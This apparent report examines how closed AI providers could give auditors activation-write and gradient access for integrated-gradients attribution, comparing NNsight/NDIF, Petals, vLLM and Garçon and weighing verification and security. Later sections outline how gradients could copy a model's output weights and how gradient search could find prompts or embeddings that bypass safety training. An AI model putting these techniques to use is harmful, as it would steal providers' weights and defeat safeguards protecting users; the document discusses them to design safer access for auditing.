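Explicit α values and weights let the caller use any quadrature rule or add points in a later request. The list of vectors allows discretized paths, but in the example the caller then has to upload all 819 MB. If the server can apply Monotonize, the caller can instead send the token ids of the anchors, which take about 200 kB.

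The request doesn't need to specify a chunk size, because the server can check how much memory is free. The server can also detect the first changed position and choose the restart layer itself.

These fields can't describe a path like the one in *IG²*, where each gradient determines the next point. To support such a path, the server must either offer the path search as a built-in option or run the caller's code between steps.

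## Which systems offer both kinds of access, and what could a closed provider offer?

Researchers have built interfaces that allow both writing and gradients. The ones open to outsiders run open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware could run themselves. For closed models, the clearest example is a tool that Anthropic described in 2021 and used internally.

We can compare these systems by asking whether the caller can write embeddings or activations, whether the server returns gradients at the written point, and whether the loop over path points can run on the server. Integrated gradients normally needs the first two. The third matters for long prompts, because a loop on the caller's machine sends a lot of data over the network.

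### NNsight with NDIF

With NNsight, a researcher writes PyTorch code that specifies what to read or change at each layer. NNsight turns this code into what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph. The graph's getters copy values out of the model's computation, and its setters put new values in. NDIF runs the graph together with the model and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

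The graph must not be circular, so a caller can't use a value from layer 10 to overwrite layer 5 in the same forward pass. This restriction doesn't affect layer integrated gradients, because the caller reads the two endpoint activations in earlier runs and writes blends of them in later ones.

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) gives a short code example that combines writing and gradients. The code marks a new vector as needing a gradient, assigns it to an MLP's output, and starts a backward pass from a loss computed on the last logits. With one more line to save the gradient, it would compute the gradient at one path point of layer integrated gradients. But the example uses an imaginary trillion-parameter model, so it shows only what Bau intended NDIF to do.

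Sources disagree about whether NDIF returns gradients. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list gradients among NNsight's features and say that adding "remote=True" to an experiment sends it to NDIF. PyPI's *nnsight* page also says that the same code runs locally and remotely, although its remote example only reads an activation. But a guide on Smithery, a directory of tools for AI agents, says that gradients don't work remotely. The guide may be out of date, since it starts the backward pass differently from the PyPI page and NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*.

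A caller can test whether the server returns the gradient for the vector they wrote. They write a vector p at some layer, request the gradient g there, and run the model again with p moved a small distance h along a direction d. If the gradient is right, the scalar target should change by about h(g · d), apart from rounding. If g is zero but the target changes, the server has probably returned the gradient for the layer's discarded output.

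NDIF's guide also shows how to run several backward passes from one forward pass, which is useful for scoring each token of an answer separately.

NDIF keeps models loaded and lets many researchers share the same copy, which helps because few academic groups can run the largest models themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that score below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

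NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B and gpt-oss-20B, both open-weight, among its models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes NDIF as a service for US researchers, and lmprobe's *Remote Execution* page says only users in the US can access it. *eDIF* (2025) studied the feasibility of a European equivalent, using computers at the university in Erlangen-Nürnberg and advice from the NDIF team.

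### Petals and vLLM

Petals passes the first two tests. Users can change activations on their own machines, and Petals can run backward passes because its designers wanted to let users train small additions to a model. Petals fails the third test because the loop has to run on the user's machine.

vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models, allows writing without gradients. According to vLLM's documentation, it accepts a list of embeddings in place of a text prompt if the operator turns this option on. Smithery's guide notes that gradients don't work with vLLM. For short prompts, a caller could still compute integrated gradients by measuring slopes with extra forward passes. They would need the model's embedding table to build the path points, which is easy to get for an open-weight model. They couldn't use this option for layer integrated gradients, because it replaces only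 the embeddings.

*vLLM-Lens* adds access to the residual stream. It ran an evaluation on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on four machines, so working with the internals of a very large model is practical on a fast inference server. But integrated gradients also needs a backward pass, which these servers leave out because generating text doesn't require one.

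### Garçon

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool Anthropic built for research on its own models. A researcher starts a server for a model, connects to it from a notebook, and attaches functions to named points inside the model. Each function receives the tensor at its point and can return a replacement for the model to use. Researchers can also supply a loss function and run backward passes from it with the other functions still attached.

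The functions run on the server and can keep data between runs. Elhage and colleagues use this to find the ten tokens that activate a neuron most strongly, out of potentially millions of examples, without downloading every activation. A researcher could likewise add up the gradients along a path on the server and download only the average.

Elhage and colleagues used Garçon for essentially all their interpretability work, and other teams at Anthropic adopted it. It took about 1,000 lines of code on top of the company's existing software for running large models. Anthropic may use something different today, but Garçon shows that a developer of closed models could build this kind of interface without much code. Garçon relied on trust between colleagues, so an interface for outsiders would need much more protection.

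| System | What the caller can write | Gradient at the written point | Loop on the server | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight with NDIF | embeddings and activations | yes by design; reports about remote use conflict | yes | open-weight |
| Petals | embeddings and activations | yes | no | open-weight |
| Garçon, as of 2021 | activations at named points | yes | yes | Anthropic's own, for its staff |
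| vLLM | embeddings | no | no | whatever the operator hosts |

### Commercial APIs and categories of access

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial APIs didn't provide the activations and gradients researchers need. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude that closed models are not sufficient for research on a model's internal mechanisms. They define a closed model as a system that accepts text and returns text, so their conclusion doesn't apply to a provider that keeps its weights secret but offers something like Garçon.

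Fine-tuning services don't provide the access that integrated gradients requires. The server runs the model on ordinary token inputs, computes gradients with respect to the weights, and uses them to update the model. The customer can normally use the updated model but doesn't receive the gradients. Still, a provider that sells fine-tuning already runs backward passes for its customers.

Google Cloud, for example, sells attribution as a finished result through its explanation service. Its customers can check the scores against their own copy of the model, but users of a closed chat model couldn't do this because they have no copy.

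An auditor may negotiate for more access than the public API offers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* tabulates the methods available with black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Grey-box access includes observing embeddings and activations, but the ability to change a model's internal states appears only under white-box access, in the same entry as gradients.

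Some servers, such as vLLM, accept embeddings but return no gradients. Others return gradients, but only for ordinary prompts. Both kinds offer more than the table's grey-box entry and less than its white-box entry, but only the first kind allows integrated gradients. The white-box entry also refers to "training signals", which could mean derivatives with respect to the weights, so an agreement should specify which derivatives it covers.

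The level of access also matters for regulation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes. The paper matches these three standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, in that order. If this matching is right, a company could meet the first two standards without offering write access or gradients.

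### General write and gradient calls

A closed provider could offer a single general operation. The caller sends one or more path points as vectors, names the layer they belong to, and chooses a scalar target. The server returns the target's value and gradient at each point.

The best argument for this design is that the provider doesn't have to decide which attribution methods to support. Layer integrated gradients works at any layer where the provider allows writing. Callers can use any baseline, move the path closer to real words, or let each gradient determine the next point, as *IG²* does. They can also check the results, because they have the individual gradients and can test any of them with an extra forward pass.

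The disadvantages are that callers transfer a lot of data and that full gradients reveal a lot about the model. The server could reduce both by returning one score per token at each path point instead of the full gradient, as it could when it runs the loop itself. The caller would also have to send each token's displacement, but could still choose any baseline and path. Scoring individual neurons would still require the full gradient.

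### Running the researcher's code on the server

The provider could instead let researchers run their own code next to the model, as Garçon and NDIF do. This is the most flexible design. It supports every method that the general calls support, and searches like the one in *IG²* need no network round trips. Researchers can also run their checks on the server and download only a summary.

The main difficulty is security. Garçon uses a Python tool called cloudpickle to send arbitrary code to the server. This is convenient among colleagues, but an outsider's code could try to copy the weights or read other users' data. In the 2024 version of NNsight, the server instead receives a list of known tensor operations, which it can inspect before running. But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also list the model's parameters as readable, which is harmless for open-weight models but which a closed provider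 would have to block.

Bau proposes limiting how much data each user can download. A trillion parameters take up 2 TB in a 16-bit format. With a limit of 10 MB a day, one account would need about 550 years to copy them. Attributions for a 1,000-token prompt take up 4 kB, so the same limit allows a user to download them for 2,500 such prompts a day.

The limit protects smaller parts of the model less well. An embedding table with 100,000 tokens and 8,192 numbers per token takes up 1.6 GB, which one account could download in 164 days. A thousand accounts working together could copy all the weights in 200 days, so the provider also has to know who its users are.

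### A finished attribution endpoint

In the most restrictive design, the caller sends a prompt, a baseline and a scalar target, and the server returns the attributions. This is arguably the best design for secrecy, because the caller never sends a vector or receives a gradient, and for convenience, because an auditor can use it on the first day.

Callers can run layer integrated gradients only at the layers the provider includes. They can use a new baseline if they can specify it with token ids or an existing option such as zeros. They can't use a new path until the provider adds it.

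Results are also hard to verify. An auditor can check that the scores sum to the change in the target, that unchanged tokens score zero, that swapping the prompt and the baseline reverses every sign, and that the scores for the difference of two logits equal the difference of the scores for each logit. But wrong scores can pass all these checks, as the average of the two end gradients does for the earlier function F_B. Like a read-only caller, an auditor who can send only tokens can't in general tell whether the endpoint's scores are right. They can verify only special cases, such as two prompts that differ in one token.

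A small amount of write access would help an auditor check the slopes a closed provider returns. Suppose the server returns the target and each token's slope at all 50 path points of a 1,000-token prompt, or 50,000 slopes in total. The auditor picks 100 of them at random. For each one, the server moves that token slightly along its path and reports the new target, which takes one forward pass, and the auditor compares the change in the target with the reported slope. If 5 per cent of the slopes are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. This requires the server to return the target at high precision.

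These spot checks would find mistakes in the software, but a dishonest provider could fake the checks along with the scores. To rule this out, someone the auditor trusts has to run the model independently, for example on the provider's premises.

| | General write and gradient calls | Researcher's code on the server | Finished endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer integrated gradients | at layers open to writing | at layers open to the code | at layers the provider includes |
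| New baselines | any | any | token ids and existing options |
| New paths | any | any | only after the provider adds them |
| Checking the result | recompute from the gradients | run one's own checks | consistency checks; more with spot checks |
| What leaves the server | gradients, or one number per token and path point | what the researcher saves, up to a limit | finished scores |

In all three designs, the auditor must also know which model produced the result. Michaelov and colleagues note, for example, that the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. They suggest that providers let users choose an exact version and keep older ones available for a reasonable time, but they know of none that guarantees this.

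Closed systems may also add hidden instructions to a prompt or filter the output. Hidden instructions that stay fixed along the path don't cause a completeness gap, but they can change how the visible tokens affect the answer. An attribution should therefore come with the model version and a note on whether the server added any text.

### What gradients reveal about the weights

According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model, and possibly even its weights. The last layer shows how. The model computes the logit of token j as the dot product of the final activation a, after normalisation, with a row of weights U_j:

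$$F = U_j\cdot a, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = U_j$$

The gradient for each token is that token's row of weights in the output table, so a caller who requests it for every token in the vocabulary can copy the whole table. A provider that offers read-only gradients at this layer is therefore just as exposed as one that also allows writing.

A caller who can write activations can recover the table even faster. If the caller sets the final activation to 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the logits are one column of the table, so 8,192 such runs, one for each position, give all the columns. The figures in the following table are for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 runs a day.

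| What the server returns for the final activation | Runs to copy the output table | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All logits, for an activation the caller writes | 8,192 | about 8 days |
| The full gradient of one logit | 100,000 | 100 days |
| One attribution score for one logit, for activations the caller writes | 819 million | over 2,000 years |

In the last row, each score is the dot product of U_j with a displacement the caller chose, so the caller needs 8,192 scores to work out one row of the table. Returning less detail and limiting the number of runs therefore work well together, but neither is enough alone, because the scores still contain information about the weights and a quota on full gradients only delays the copying. A provider can also block callers from writing to the final activation or taking gradients there.

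A caller can learn some of this information without writing or gradients. Every list of logits is a combination of the same 8,192 columns, so a caller with enough complete lists can work out the number of columns, which is also the length of the model's activations. The paper cites an attack that used log-probabilities to learn such details. A provider that already returns many log-probabilities already faces this part of the risk.

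Deeper layers are harder to copy, but a caller can learn about them from gradients too. For a single neuron F = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), the gradient is (0, 0) where the neuron is off and (6, −3) where it is on. A caller who finds two nearby points on either side of the boundary can subtract the gradients and get the neuron's input weights, (2, −1), multiplied by 3. The gradients along an integrated gradients path are the kind of data this attack needs. A real language model would be much harder to copy this way because it has many layers and often smooth activation functions. Even so, a provider would take a greater risk by returning full gradients at points the caller chooses than by returning only a sum for each token.

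### Misuse

Gradients can also help someone find prompts that get around a model's safety training. If the scalar target measures how likely the model is to begin a harmful answer, a caller can use the gradient at the prompt to estimate the effect of replacing any token with another. They can then test the most promising replacements and repeat. Withholding write access doesn't prevent this, because the search only needs to read gradients. The resulting prompt is ordinary text that anyone can paste into the public version of the model.

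Write access adds a different risk, because a caller can search for embeddings that lead to a harmful answer even if no text would produce those embeddings, and a text filter can't check them. Evaluators attack a model's internal values because doing so can uncover dangerous behaviour that prompts miss. But integrated gradients needs only the target and its gradient at each path point, so the provider can refuse to generate text from written vectors. Someone who found a harmful vector also couldn't paste it into an ordinary chat.

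An endpoint that returns only finished attribution scores gives an attacker less information than raw gradients would, but the scores still show which words make a harmful answer more or less likely. The provider could limit which target outputs users can choose, but auditors may need those same targets to find out why a model refuses or complies. Vetting users would avoid this conflict better than removing the targets for everyone.

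### Cost and vetted access

A provider can charge for the computation, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that companies may lack people with the time or experience to set up safe access. A provider whose inference servers have no backward pass would also need a separate deployment to run these requests. But providers that train and fine-tune their own models already have most of the necessary software.

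A provider could offer a finished endpoint to ordinary customers and reserve write and gradient calls for vetted researchers. For auditors, the paper suggests temporary accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what the work requires, logs of what each person did, and non-disclosure agreements.

For the most sensitive work, an evaluator could visit the provider's premises and use full gradients and any integration path there, without taking the gradients away. The provider would need staff to supervise the visit, and the evaluator would need enough time. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who had to learn an unfamiliar interface in that week would have little time left for the attributions.

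Bau suggests that a neutral organisation could host closed models, with technical protection against copying the weights. The provider wouldn't have to trust a competitor, and the auditor wouldn't have to rely on the provider to run the checks. But the provider would have to let its weights leave its servers, which may worry it more than gradient requests do.
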